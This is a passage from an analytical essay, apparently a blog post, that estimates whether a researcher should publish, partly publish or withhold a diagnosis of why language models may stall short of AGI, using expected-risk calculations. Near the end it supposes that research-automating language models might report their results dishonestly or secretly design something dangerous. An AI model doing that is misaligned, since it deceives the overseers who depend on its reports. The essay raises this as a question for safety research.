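If a harmful overhang means that an extra year of waiting adds a point to the risk instead of removing one, publishing is better by 0.038 + 0.0108, or about 0.049 points, and it is the better choice in every world in the example. More realistically, she may be unsure which way delay changes the risk. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a year's delay lowers the risk by a point and a 30 per cent chance that it raises it by a point, bringing AGI forward by a year adds 0.4 points of risk on average. For the confident researcher, whose h is 0.206, silence is then better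 by 0.044 points instead of 0.168.

The length of the delay affects both sides. If somebody else will publish the same diagnosis in a month, the labs gain only a month from hers, but her colleagues also get only an extra month of better planning. Suppose the benefit in a stall shrinks in proportion to the delay, while the benefit of correction if scaling succeeds does not. If the delay is *T* years, the net gain from publishing is

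0.008 + (0.03 − h)*T* points.

With the original h, this is positive for any delay, but it falls from 0.027 points for a one-year delay to about 0.010 for a one-month delay. With h at 0.206, silence is better unless somebody else will publish within about 17 days. A shorter delay therefore makes the decision less important but usually doesn't change which choice is better.

Some benefits of publishing don't depend on how long silence would delay the diagnosis. A diagnosis that reaches a legislator the week before a vote may affect a law for ten years, even if another researcher would have published it a month later. If all the benefit in a stall is of this kind, the confident researcher should publish whenever somebody else is less than about ten weeks behind her.

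### Partial disclosure as a third option

She could also publish her conclusion with some testable predictions but withhold the mechanism. Suppose this has half the benefits of full publication in each world and a tenth of its chance of bringing AGI forward. The net gain is then 0.019 − 0.1h. The table compares the three choices, in percentage points of risk avoided relative to silence.

| h | Publish everything | Publish conclusion and predictions | Stay silent |
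|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.062 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.206 | −0.168 | −0.002 | 0 |

Partial disclosure is best when h is between about 0.02 and 0.19. Below that range, it would make her give up useful discussion to avoid a small danger, and above it, sharing even the conclusion would reveal too much. The range is wide because partial disclosure keeps half the benefit and removes nine-tenths of the danger.

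Both fractions are guesses, and the first may be too high because readers tend to discount a conclusion presented without reasons. If partial disclosure gives only a quarter of the benefits, it is best when h is between about 0.03 and 0.095.

Publishing the conclusion without the mechanism may work especially badly if scaling succeeds. Full publication helps in that case mainly by letting readers find the mistake in the diagnosis, which they can't do if the mechanism is missing. The conclusion alone can still make people complacent if they trust its author.

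Minimax regret again gives an odd result, because its recommendation depends on whether the researcher includes a very unlikely world. There is about one chance in 900 that the labs act on the conclusion alone and AGI arrives a year earlier. If she includes that world, partial disclosure has a worst regret of 0.975 points, and the rule still favours silence. If she leaves it out as too unlikely, the worst regret from partial disclosure falls to 0.025 points, half that of silence, and the rule favours partial disclosure.

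### If language models find the missing idea

Language models might stall short of AGI but still be good enough at research to find the idea that replaces them. The conclusion that they won't become AGI would then be true, but anyone who relaxed because of it would be making a serious mistake, since the models would still be the reason AGI arrived soon.

With models doing much of the searching, silence delays less, but a lab is more likely to use any given post. Suppose the mixed world takes up 25 of the 60 percentage points that she gave to a stall. In that world, publication brings AGI forward by only a tenth of a year, which costs a tenth of a point, but the chance that somebody acts on a correct and new mechanism rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The expected cost of publishing is then

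0.35 × 0.018 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.054 × 0.1 = 0.0077 points,

where 0.018 and 0.054 are the chances that the mechanism is right, new and acted on in each kind of stall. If the benefits stay the same, the net gain from publishing rises slightly, from 0.027 points to 0.030. For the researcher who puts the other chances at 0.7, again with 0.9 for action in the mixed world, silence is still better, but by 0.093 points instead of 0.168.

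The benefits of sharing a diagnosis might be smaller if language models do the research that leads to AGI, because less safety work would be misdirected. People would need to know whether those models report their results honestly and whether they are secretly designing something dangerous. Safety work on language models would help with that, even if the AI they eventually built was of a completely different kind. A diagnosis would still help researchers prepare for that new kind of AI.

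*No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* argues that a company whose systems could automate AI research would have a strong incentive to hide this and use it to extend its lead. Outside safety researchers might then learn what the new AI was like only when the company released it or something went wrong. Publishing a diagnosis may also be more valuable because it would give them some idea of what to prepare for, but it would help the company's rivals catch up too.
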